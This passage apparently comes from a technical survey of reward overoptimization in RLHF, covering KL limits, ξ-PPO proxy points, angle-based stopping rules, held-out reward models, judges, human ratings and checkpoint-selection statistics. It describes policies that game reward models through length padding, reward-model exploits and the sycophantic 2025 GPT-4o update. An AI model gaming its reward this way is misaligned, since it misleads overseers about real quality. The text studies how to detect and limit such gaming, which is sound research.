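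Changing the reward is another option. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but needed no penalty when the reward model was trained to score unfamiliar responses cautiously.

### Guarantees from a small KL

KL depends only on the final policy and the reference policy, so any guarantee based on it applies equally to penalized and stopped runs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives one for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. A policy can then raise or lower the average reward by at most σ·√(2·KL), so the bound also limits how far gold reward can fall.

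At 0.02 nats, the average gold reward can change by at most 0.2σ, which is a useful limit. At 10 nats, the limit is 4.5σ. If gold reward lies between 0 and 1, the limit is √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at 2 nats and so rules nothing out from there on. Both budgets in the teacher–student experiment were too large for these limits to be useful.

A small KL can still allow rare responses to become much more common. A response that the reference policy never gives stays impossible at any finite KL, but a kind of response with a reference probability of one in a billion can rise to about 1 in 150 at a KL of only 0.1 nats, which makes it nearly seven million times as common. If those responses are harmful, a test of 300 responses would contain about two harmful ones on average.

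## Stopping rules that use measurements of the true reward

A KL limit restricts how far gold reward can fall, but it doesn't show where gold reward peaks. Two proposals from 2023 use some knowledge of gold reward to choose the stopping point. One measures gold reward in trial runs, finds the proxy reward at which it peaks, and keeps the proxy reward at that value in later runs. The other assumes a limit on how much the proxy and gold rewards can differ, and stops when another training step could lower gold reward.

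### Proxy points for two rewards

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The reward had two components, METEOR and an intent score. METEOR measures how closely the model's line matches the line a person wrote in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

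Moskovitz and colleagues used an evaluation score in place of gold reward. The score combines six automatic measures of overlap with the human-written line and of variety in the text. They chose these measures because the score rises and then falls as either component of the reward increases, not because it tracks what people prefer. The experiment therefore tests whether a method can stop near a peak, but it is weak evidence about whether people would like the result.

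Moskovitz and colleagues first trained GPT-2 with PPO on one component at a time, with no KL penalty. As each of the two components increased, the evaluation score rose, peaked and then fell. They call the component's value at the peak its proxy point, because beyond it the component stops being a useful proxy.

Components that rise together make these points harder to find. Suppose gold reward is (4x − x²) + (4y − y²), where x and y are two component rewards that start at 0. Each component is best at 2, and the highest possible gold reward is 8. If training on x also raises y half as fast, gold reward peaks at x = 2.4 rather than 2, because between those values the gain from y outweighs the harm from x. Stopping at the peak gives a gold reward of 7.2, so no stopping time on this path reaches 8. Waiting until y reaches 2 takes x to 4 and reduces gold reward to 4.

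Moskovitz and colleagues therefore looked for both proxy points together. They fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of the two components and took its highest point, at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. These values differed from those found for each component alone. They are also predictions, because they come from the fitted surface rather than from a run.

### Holding each reward at its proxy point

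The most successful of the methods, ξ-PPO, solves this problem, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the proxy points:

minimize KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[r₁] = θ₁ and E[r₂] = θ₂

This reverses a KL budget by fixing the reward and minimizing the KL divergence. The Lagrange-multiplier argument from the three-response example gives the solution π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y)). With only one reward, this is the tilted policy with β = 1/λ, so a reward target is another way to set the strength of a KL penalty. In the three-response example, a target proxy reward of 0.91, a KL budget of 0.80 nats and a penalty with β = 0.5 all define the same policy.

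The method learns one multiplier, ξ, for each reward. The basic update is

new ξᵢ = ξᵢ + α·(θᵢ − E[rᵢ])

so a reward below its target gains weight and a reward above it loses weight. PPO then uses a weighted sum of three advantages:

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂)·A_KL + w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂, where wᵢ = tanh(ξᵢ)

A_KL is the advantage for staying close to the reference policy. Early in training, the two rewards might have weights of 0.9 each, which leaves 0.2 for A_KL. When the rewards reach their targets and their weights fall to 0.3, the weight on A_KL rises to 1.4. A reward's weight can also become negative, which pushes the reward back down when it is too high.

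Moskovitz and colleagues compared five methods:

| Method | Objective | What happened to the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with an adaptive KL controller | No reward targets |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the squared distance of each reward from its proxy point | Not reported |
| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum, with each reward at or below its proxy point | Stayed below the proxy points |
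| μ-PPO | Minimize KL, with each reward at or above its proxy point | Reached them, and intent kept rising |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL, with each reward equal to its proxy point | Stayed close to them |

They published the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. All five methods scored between roughly 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. ξ-PPO finished highest, slightly ahead of μ-PPO, and both did better than PPO with the KL controller. The comparison was fair to PPO because the team chose its reward weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The team found the proxy points using runs without a KL penalty, but didn't include those runs in the main comparison. The comparison therefore doesn't show how ξ-PPO compares with an unpenalized run on both rewards, stopped at its best point.

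Two further tests support the thresholds. Lowering both by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off lower, and raising both by 10% led to overoptimization. Proxy points fitted jointly also worked better than those fitted separately. In training runs three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, whose fixed weights suited the original length.

All-PPO did worse, probably because its multipliers and rewards oscillated. With this kind of training, at most the averages over a run are guaranteed to converge, so a single checkpoint can be far from the target, as can also happen with the adaptive KL controller.

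The evaluation score reflected conversation quality poorly. In one sample, a speaker says they really wanted to get into NYU. In the original dialogue, the other person replies with sympathy, but the ξ-PPO model replies "What did you do?"

### Searching for the thresholds in one run

Finding proxy points from ten trial runs takes a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for them during a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, an optimization method that needs only measured scores, not gradients. With two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds. Each step reflects the worst pair across the other two to get a new pair, trains the policy with ξ-PPO until it reaches those thresholds, and measures the evaluation score there. Depending on that score, the search goes further in the same direction or turns back.

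The starting pairs have to be near the untrained model's scores, since the search would otherwise propose combinations that the policy cannot reach. Moskovitz and colleagues also limited each pair to an eighth of the total training steps. The search took 256,000 steps and achieved strong evaluation scores, while ξ-PPO took about 1.4 million steps, including its ten trial runs. Some searches stopped at a local maximum, and they caution that few combinations of the two rewards were reachable, so the search could easily have started near a good one.

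### The same method with a learned reward model

A proxy-reward threshold that suits unpenalized runs may not suit penalized ones, as in OpenAI's 2022 comparison. In the three-response example with C worth −2, gold reward peaks at a proxy reward of 0.52 on the path of tilted policies, but on the ordinary-gradient path it keeps rising until proxy reward is almost 1. If someone measured the peak on the ordinary-gradient path and then used ξ-PPO to hold proxy reward at 1, the policy would answer C 24% of the time. Its gold reward would be 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the reference policy. Moskovitz and colleagues also applied thresholds from unpenalized runs to runs that minimize KL, and this worked in their experiment.

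ξ-PPO worked less well with a language-model reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplemented it in 2025 with a 7-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The researchers set the threshold at the most cautious proxy point they found across several unpenalized runs. The method kept proxy reward near this threshold, but gold reward kept changing and response length varied unpredictably.

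Policies with the same average proxy reward can have different gold rewards. In the three-response example, a policy that answers B 80% of the time and A 20% has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a gold reward of 0.8. A policy that answers C 40% of the time and A 60% has the same proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.8. Minimizing KL should eventually select one policy at each proxy reward, but the 2025 paper reports that training with multipliers was unstable.

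The paper's own method, behavior-supported policy optimization, limits which tokens the policy uses rather than how much reward it gets. Its reward model outputs both a score and a prediction of the next token, learned from the responses in its training data. When the policy produces a token that this prediction gives a probability below 0.0001, the method sets the training target for PPO's value function to −15 at that point. The policy learns to avoid such tokens, and other tokens keep their usual targets.

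The method depends on the reward model being less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. The paper tested this in three PPO runs, where the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons between supported responses, but on 58% to 62% of comparisons with unsupported ones.

This may explain why the method avoided overoptimization at KL values where KL penalties of several strengths did not. A KL penalty discourages every kind of drift, including drift toward responses that the reward model can score reliably, and it still allows a small drift toward responses that the reward model cannot score reliably.

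In another test, with GPT-4o as the judge, stopping PPO halfway through training would not have closed the gap. Ordinary PPO without a KL penalty won 50.8% of comparisons with the initial model at that point and 46.8% at the end, while the behavior-supported policy won 57.5% and 61.5%. Only these two checkpoints of each run were tested, so PPO may have had a better one in between. The behavior-supported method also cannot correct a reward model that misjudges responses like those in its own training data.

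### The angle between proxy and gold reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a bound on how much the two rewards can disagree. They study small Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for the action it takes in each. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, η, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward.

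The occupancy measures of all policies form a solid with flat sides, with deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in this space in which reward rises fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the two reward functions disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies in the same order.

With one prompt and three responses, the occupancy measure is just the three probabilities, and the solid is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The cosine of the angle is the ordinary correlation between the proxy scores and the gold scores, with every response counted equally. The proxy scores are 0, 1 and 2, as before, and people rate A at 0 and B at 1:

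| Gold reward of C | Correlation with the proxy | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0° |
| 1 | 0.87 | 30° |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| −2 | −0.65 | 131° |

Karwowski and colleagues explain overoptimization using steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest per unit of distance. Inside the solid, this is the direction of the proxy reward, so gold reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the path reaches a side of the solid, it must turn to follow that side, and the new direction may lower gold reward.

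Suppose C has a gold reward of 0.5. From the reference policy, steepest ascent moves probability from A to C until A's probability reaches zero, leaving B at 0.19. This raises gold reward from 0.195 to 0.595. Steepest ascent then moves probability from B to C, which raises proxy reward from 1.81 to 2 but lowers gold reward to 0.5.

### When the rule stops, and why gold reward cannot fall

The rule needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards. Before each step, it calculates how much proxy reward the step would gain per unit of distance. Training stops the first time that

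(proxy gain) / ‖η_next − η_now‖ < sin(θ)·‖R₁‖

where R₁ is the proxy reward function, without any part that makes no difference between policies. ‖R₁‖ is the largest gain per unit of distance that any step could achieve.

The guarantee follows from adding two angles. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises proxy reward by cos(φ)·‖R₁‖ per unit of distance. Gold reward's direction is at most θ from the proxy's, so it is at most φ + θ from the step. The step cannot lower gold reward if φ + θ is at most 90°, which is equivalent to cos(φ) ≥ sin(θ). The rule allows only steps that meet this condition, so gold reward never falls.

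In the triangle, ‖R₁‖ is √2, or about 1.41. The path gains 1.41 per unit of distance in its first part and 0.71 along the edge. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 1.22, so the rule stops the run when it reaches the edge, where gold reward would begin to fall. With θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.71, so the rule lets the run continue. This is safe because B and C are equally good at that angle and gold reward is constant along the edge.

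With steepest ascent, the gain per unit of distance never increases as training continues. Once a step fails the test, all later steps therefore fail too, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the stopping point has the best worst-case gold reward on the path. With other optimizers, the rule may stop too soon, but the guarantee still holds. If θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule.

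Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180°, but the argument works only up to 90°. Beyond that, any step that raises proxy reward could lower gold reward. When C is worth −2, the angle is 131°, so no amount of training is guaranteed to be safe. The tilted policies still improve gold reward at first in that case, so a guarantee that must hold for every possible gold reward can rule out training that would help.

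The same paper also derives a penalty for finding the best worst case among all policies, whereas the stopping rule does so only along one path. The objective to maximize is the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of η perpendicular to the proxy's direction, with a weight proportional to tan(θ). This is not a KL penalty and uses no reference policy. The experiments tested only the stopping rule.

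### What the guarantee costs

The experiments used grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In each one, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, used one as the gold reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies at different angles. They knew both rewards, so they could calculate θ. Finding the exact path of steepest ascent took too much computation even here, so they approximated it using two standard methods that train policies with gradually less randomness.

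Gold reward fell at high optimization pressure in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it often gave up a lot of gold reward:

| Environment | Average gold reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff to avoid | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

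The ranges cover the two training methods. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. In the environments with random transitions, the typical run lost almost nothing, and the 10% average came from a minority of runs with large losses.

Gold reward never fell in 81% of the runs, so stopping early could not improve it there. For the other runs, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early left gold reward higher on average only if it would otherwise have fallen by more than about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. Individual runs varied widely around that line. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding overoptimization is essential. A developer with only a loose bound on the angle would have to stop at the same point or sooner.

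They also suggest a less wasteful use of the rule. When the stopping condition is met, the developer could collect more information about gold reward, improve the proxy, reduce θ and continue training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if the angle eventually shrinks to zero.

### Whether a developer could know enough

The two rules and the behavior-supported method require different information:

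| Method | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Proxy points from trial runs | Gold reward throughout several runs that go past the peak |
| Proxy points from a single run | Gold reward at each pair of thresholds |
| Angle rule | An upper bound on the angle, and distances between occupancy measures |
| Behavior-supported optimization | The reward model's training data, but no gold reward |

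Karwowski and colleagues propose estimating the angle from how much data the reward model was trained on, or from expert judgments of gold reward. Even a good estimate would not be enough for a language model, because the angle counts every possible response equally, including strings of random tokens the policy would never write. A reward model could agree with people on all plausible responses and still be at a large angle to their judgments.

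The number of possible responses also makes the test too strict. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, and a step moves probability from one response to another that scores two standard deviations higher. The gain per unit of distance is 0.14% of the maximum, ‖R₁‖, so the step passes the test only if θ is below about 0.08°. To come close to the maximum, a step must change the probabilities of nearly all million responses in proportion to their scores. A language model has far more than a million possible responses, so the rule would stop almost any real run immediately.

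Measuring the correlation on the policy's own responses is more practical, but that correlation can change as the policy changes, so the guarantee no longer applies. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked such a correlation while training a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward and its correlation with the proxy stayed near zero. A correlation of zero corresponds to 90°, where the angle rule allows no training unless the step is exactly in the proxy's direction. The true reward also had no clear peak, so it could not have been used to find a proxy reward at which to stop. The researchers could make these measurements because they could compute the true reward automatically, and a developer who can do that could often train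 on it directly.

Proxy points are easier to measure for a language model, but they require many ratings if people supply the gold reward. At 400 ratings per measurement, as in the earlier gold-curve example, taking ten measurements in each of ten trial runs would require 40,000 ratings. The single-run search would require about 3,200 ratings, since it tests at least eight pairs of thresholds if it uses all its steps. The results also apply to only one reward model. METEOR and the intent score have fixed scales, but a learned reward model's scores do not, so anyone who retrains the model would have to find the proxy points again.

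Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to gold reward, and suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings. A developer could also use those ratings to keep the best-rated checkpoint. That avoids relying on a proxy threshold, which did not keep gold reward steady in the 2025 experiment. With several reward models, however, the best checkpoint may still do worse than separate targets could, as in the example where stopping gives 7.2 out of a possible 8.

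## Choosing a checkpoint with held-out reward models, judges and human ratings

Teams need a score to rank checkpoints and keep the best one. The reward model used in training is unsuitable because its score usually keeps rising after gold reward has peaked. Published training pipelines use several substitutes. These only approximate gold reward, but one can still locate the peak if its errors differ from those that training exploits.

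| Signal | What it can catch | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model | Errors peculiar to the first model's data | Half the comparisons, if the two models split one dataset | The same annotators teach both models the same mistake |
| Language-model judge | Repetition, evasion, many factual errors | A judge call or two per prompt | It may reward length and confidence, as the proxy does |
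| Human win rate | Anything raters notice and dislike | Paid time and days of delay | Noise, and raters' own liking for length or flattery |
| Benchmark suite | Lost skill in mathematics, code or reasoning | Computing time | It doesn't measure tone or usefulness in open-ended answers |
| Response length | Padding | Almost nothing | It cannot separate padding from useful detail |

### Human ratings at increasing KL

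In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI language models to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimize policies against a reward model before its scores became useless, they trained policies with PPO at a range of KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posts' authors had written.

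Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization. At larger KL values, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers' preference for the summaries fell. The reward model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preferences.

Three of the policies trained on this reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Their final KLs were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively, so halving the coefficient raised the KL fivefold. Each policy came from the end of a separate penalized run. A team that stopped a single run early would see the same human-preference curve only if early stopping and a KL penalty produced equally good policies at equal KL. OpenAI's 2022 experiment found that they did, though not under every hyperparameter setting.

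Human ratings are the closest substitute for gold reward, but they are noisy when two checkpoints are alike. The best labelers agreed with researchers on about 85% of the easiest pairs, while the weakest agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained policy. If one checkpoint is better than another on 60% of prompts, and labelers pick the better response 65% of the time, the better checkpoint wins only 53% of the ratings (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35). The team then needs about 1,100 ratings for that three-point lead over 50% to equal two standard errors. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many ratings.

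Labelers' standards can also drift between batches of ratings, which matters if a team rates early checkpoints one week and late ones another. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues compared the supervised model's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches. The result of this comparison stayed roughly constant.

The trained policies also wrote longer summaries than people did, which complicated the comparison. The team fitted a logistic regression that predicted each verdict from the identities of the two policies and the log ratio of their summary lengths. Setting that log ratio to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. The adjustment lowered the trained models' win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

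The reward model had a stronger bias toward length than people did. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Tracking summary length during training can help a team notice a policy exploiting this bias, but the team still needs people to judge whether the longer summaries are better.

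### A second reward model from the other half of the data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained policies ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters against the first reward model and used the second only to score the policies' responses.

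A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the team subtracted each model's average score on a common held-out dataset before comparing them. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave the policy a higher average score than the test reward model, and the team interpreted the gap as overoptimization.

Bai and colleagues barely penalized KL in these runs. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically below about 0.1 points of reward. They say the penalty might have been unnecessary. The test model's curve is therefore close to what a team relying on early stopping alone would see.

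A gap between the two scores can appear while gold reward is still rising. If the training model's errors are independent noise, for example, the second model's score rises more slowly than the first's from the beginning. Stopping when a gap appears may therefore be too soon. The second model can also share some of the first model's errors, so waiting for its score to peak may mean stopping too late. Bai and colleagues call these shared errors correlated robustness failures and say that their experiments are not conclusive because of them.

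The three-response example shows how much a partly shared error matters. The training model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, people rate C at −2, and an unpenalized run follows the tilted policies. A second reward model scores A and B correctly but may be wrong about C. The team stops when the second model's average score peaks:

| Second model's score for C | KL at its peak (nats) | Gold reward there |
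|---|---|---|
| −2 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 1 or more | No peak | Falls toward −2 |

The reference policy has a gold reward of 0.17, so using a second model with half of the first model's error on C to decide when to stop leaves the policy worse than before training. If the second model has a quarter of the error, the result is nearly as good as if it had none.

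Two halves of one dataset can easily share such an error, because the same annotators, instructions and response generators produced both. Bai and colleagues report that when crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. Earlier in the project, many policies gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Splitting the comparisons would have left the same gap in both halves.

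The team also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from its final runs. The reward model had substantially overestimated how much people would prefer the later ones. Much of the error arose because the reward model had scored one response at the end of a conversation that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked with the snapshots throughout. Even when a reward model is accurate on the held-out prompts, its scores can mislead a team if those prompts differ from real use.

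Splitting the data in half should lower reward-model accuracy by about 1.1%, since doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about that much in the summarization project. A team could choose a stopping point with the reward model trained on half the data and then retrain that model on all of it, but the stopping point may no longer be right, because the peak in the gold score depends on the reward model and its data.

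### Judges and benchmarks in recent open models

A language-model judge reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, or scores a single response. It is much cheaper than human raters and can rate every checkpoint in an afternoon. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that preference tuning reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks that use such judges, but that performance in real use does not improve in proportion. Models gained so much by writing longer answers that two of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length.

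According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning instead of checkpoints that maximized judge-scored chat benchmarks. Mathematics, code and reasoning benchmarks are less likely to share a reward model's stylistic errors because, for example, a confident tone doesn't raise the score of an answer to a mathematics problem. But they don't measure most of what people want from a chat model, so the checkpoint that scores best on them may not have the highest gold reward.

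A team can also overfit to benchmarks if it consults them for every decision. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a precaution from pretraining, where the developers used one suite of tasks to make decisions and held out four other benchmarks to detect overfitting to that suite.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage that uses 75,815 prompts from the dataset used in Anthropic's 2022 work. The reward was an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to length. The team tracked the training reward, the average response length and, every five steps, a reward-model score on prompts from a separate chat benchmark, Arena-Hard v2. The team released iteration 29.

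New prompts can reveal that a policy's gains are limited to the training prompts, but they don't expose the reward model's errors if the same model scores the responses. A reward model that scores only conversation would also be unlikely to detect damage to other abilities. In the team's earlier trials, training on the unfiltered set of prompts noticeably damaged these abilities, especially coding.

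### Selectors that share the proxy's errors

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), warns that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, and argues that a policy and its evaluator can come to share blind spots as they adapt to each other. A judge used only to rank checkpoints gives the policy no gradient, so the policy is not trained to exploit the judge's mistakes. The risk is that the judge and the reward model already make the same mistakes, for instance because both favour long, confident answers.

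Selection can also use the training signal. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) tunes the prompts and data schemas of agents that extract records from documents, without changing model weights. The scoring rubric changes between rounds, so scores from different rounds are not comparable. After the last round, the researchers freeze the rubric and use it to rescore every saved version on held-out documents. This makes the scores comparable and guards against overfitting to the training documents. But any fault in the final rubric affects the selection as well as at least the last round of training.

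Human ratings can have the same weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with users about nearly everything, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the others. Offline benchmarks looked good, and people in live comparison tests preferred the new model. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The comparison tests and the reward both relied on what users liked in the moment, so the tests were not an independent check.

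One quick check is to read the responses that the reward model scores highest, since exploits should be most common there. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes doing this after adding more training prompts failed to improve results. Many of the highest-scoring responses exploited the reward model and were worse than the responses originally selected as best. Exploits were also more frequent and more severe at higher scores. Reading a few dozen responses can show that the score is no longer reliable for ranking checkpoints, though it is not enough to rank ten checkpoints.

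Automatic text measures can also become less useful during training. ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised summarization model, but on only about 50% of pairs from the trained policy, which is chance level. A team that validated ROUGE before training would have found a weak but usable signal that was gone by the time it had checkpoints to choose from.

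### Why the best of ten checkpoints looks better than it is

Even a signal with no bias overrates the winner. Suppose that ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 50% against a fixed opponent, and that a team scores each one on its own 500 prompts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking checkpoint will score about 53.4%, which is 3.4 points too high.

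Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this error. Some prompts favour the opponent whichever checkpoint answers them, and this raises or lowers all ten scores together without affecting their order. If ρ is the correlation between two checkpoints' results on the same prompt, the expected excess is

1.54 × 2.24 × √(1 − ρ) percentage points

Neighbouring checkpoints from one run often give similar answers, so ρ may be high.

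| How the team scores its checkpoints | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 checkpoints, 500 separate prompts each | 3.4 points |
| 10 checkpoints, the same 500 prompts, ρ = 0.5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 checkpoints, the same 500 prompts, ρ = 0.8 | 1.5 points |
| 10 checkpoints, 2,000 separate prompts each | 1.7 points |
| 40 checkpoints, 500 separate prompts each | 4.8 points |
| The winner alone, rescored on new prompts | 0 |

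If the checkpoints are equally good, noise only inflates the score of the one the team picks, but if they differ, it can also make the team pick a worse one. If one checkpoint is 2 points better than another and each is tested on 500 separate prompts, the team will rank them in the wrong order 26% of the time. Testing both on the same 500 prompts, with ρ = 0.8, reduces this to 8%.

The winner's score is still inexact when all ten checkpoints are tested on the same prompts. At ρ = 0.8, the noise they share has a standard deviation of 2 points, so an easy set of prompts could inflate all ten scores. A final test on new prompts removes the selection bias, provided that the team chooses its checkpoint before the test and does not switch afterwards.

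*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure. The researchers compared the initial model and five later checkpoints on the same 150 development items. Step 100 had the highest share of outputs that rendered successfully and scored highest on four other measures. They chose that checkpoint before running the final test on 945 other items. The final test is also much more precise, because the standard error for a percentage near 50 is 1.6 points on 945 items and 4.1 points on 150. Stiennon and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2020. They selected models on 1,913 validation posts and left those posts out of their reported results.

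*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) also uses shared items, but to track how a model's behaviour changes during training. It scores 16 checkpoints of an Olmo 3 reasoning model on the same 76 tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers saved the responses and had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score them again. A team choosing a checkpoint could do the same with little extra work. If the second judge picks a different winner, the difference between the checkpoints is small or one judge has a bias that the other lacks. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two judges may share a bias.

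The number of candidates can be larger than it appears. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained an agent with each of four reward functions for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on 100 held-out runs, which makes 40 candidates. The selected checkpoint, from step 300 of training with one of the reward functions, succeeded within 20 rounds 90% of the time, compared with 76% before reinforcement learning. At a 90% success rate, the standard error for 100 runs is 3 points, so the best of 40 equally good candidates would score roughly 6 points above its true success rate. Luck alone can't explain the 14-point improvement, but it could easily explain the 2-point gap between this reward function and the simplest one, which reached 88%.

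Retesting the selected checkpoint on new prompts corrects only for luck in the selection. If the judge gives long answers 5 extra points, a checkpoint that writes long answers will get those points again on the new prompts, so its score will look stable but still be inflated.

### EvalStop: stopping after two falls in a row

With checkpoint selection, a run continues well past its peak before anyone chooses a checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule to save that computing time on shared clusters. The scheduler records each job's evaluation score at regular intervals, ends the job after the score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint.

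All of Zhang and colleagues' results come from simulated RLHF jobs, with no language models involved. The researchers designed the evaluation-score curves and added random noise. In 60% of the jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it rose until the end. The results therefore show how well the rule recognizes declines built into the simulation, and they are not evidence of how often it would be right about real training runs. The researchers say that testing it on real training records is the main validation still missing.

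In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs were RLHF and the rest were other kinds of fine-tuning. The rule stopped 99.3% of the jobs built to decline (its recall), and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were built to decline (its precision). It wrongly stopped 1.5% of the jobs that should have continued.

Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through, had a precision of 57.1% and a false-positive rate of 64.5%. This rule stops all the healthy RLHF runs, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the false-positive rate as a loss of about two thirds of them. The rate is below 100% because the jobs that should have continued also include non-RLHF jobs, which the rule never stops. By the same arithmetic, the two-fall rule's false-positive rate of 1.5% means that it stops a little over 2% of the healthy RLHF runs.

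Noise in the evaluation score made the rule less accurate:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

For a win rate near 50%, noise of 0.05 corresponds to 100 prompts per checkpoint, and noise of 0.022 to 500. The simulated scores fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after their peaks, so the declines were fairly easy to detect, but real declines can be gentler. On the gold curve fitted to OpenAI's 2022 runs, training to twice the KL at which the gold score peaks loses only 7.6% of the gain. If the gain were 20 points of win rate, that loss would be 1.5 points, less than the standard error of 2.2 points on 500 prompts.

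The interval between evaluations mattered as much as the noise. With an evaluation every 5% of a job, the rule saved 24.1% of the planned computing time. At the default interval of 15% it saved 9.9%, and at 30% only 0.7%. A job evaluated every 15% that peaks at 60% has its second fall at 90%, when little computing time is left to save. The number of falls required before stopping had a similar effect. With one fall, the rule stopped 127 jobs, although only about 92 were built to decline. With two it stopped 93, with three 57, and with four only 2.

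The simulator also had no RLHF runs that levelled off. If the true score is constant and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores are in descending order one time in six. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten, however small the noise is. The rule would probably stop a run by chance during a long plateau.

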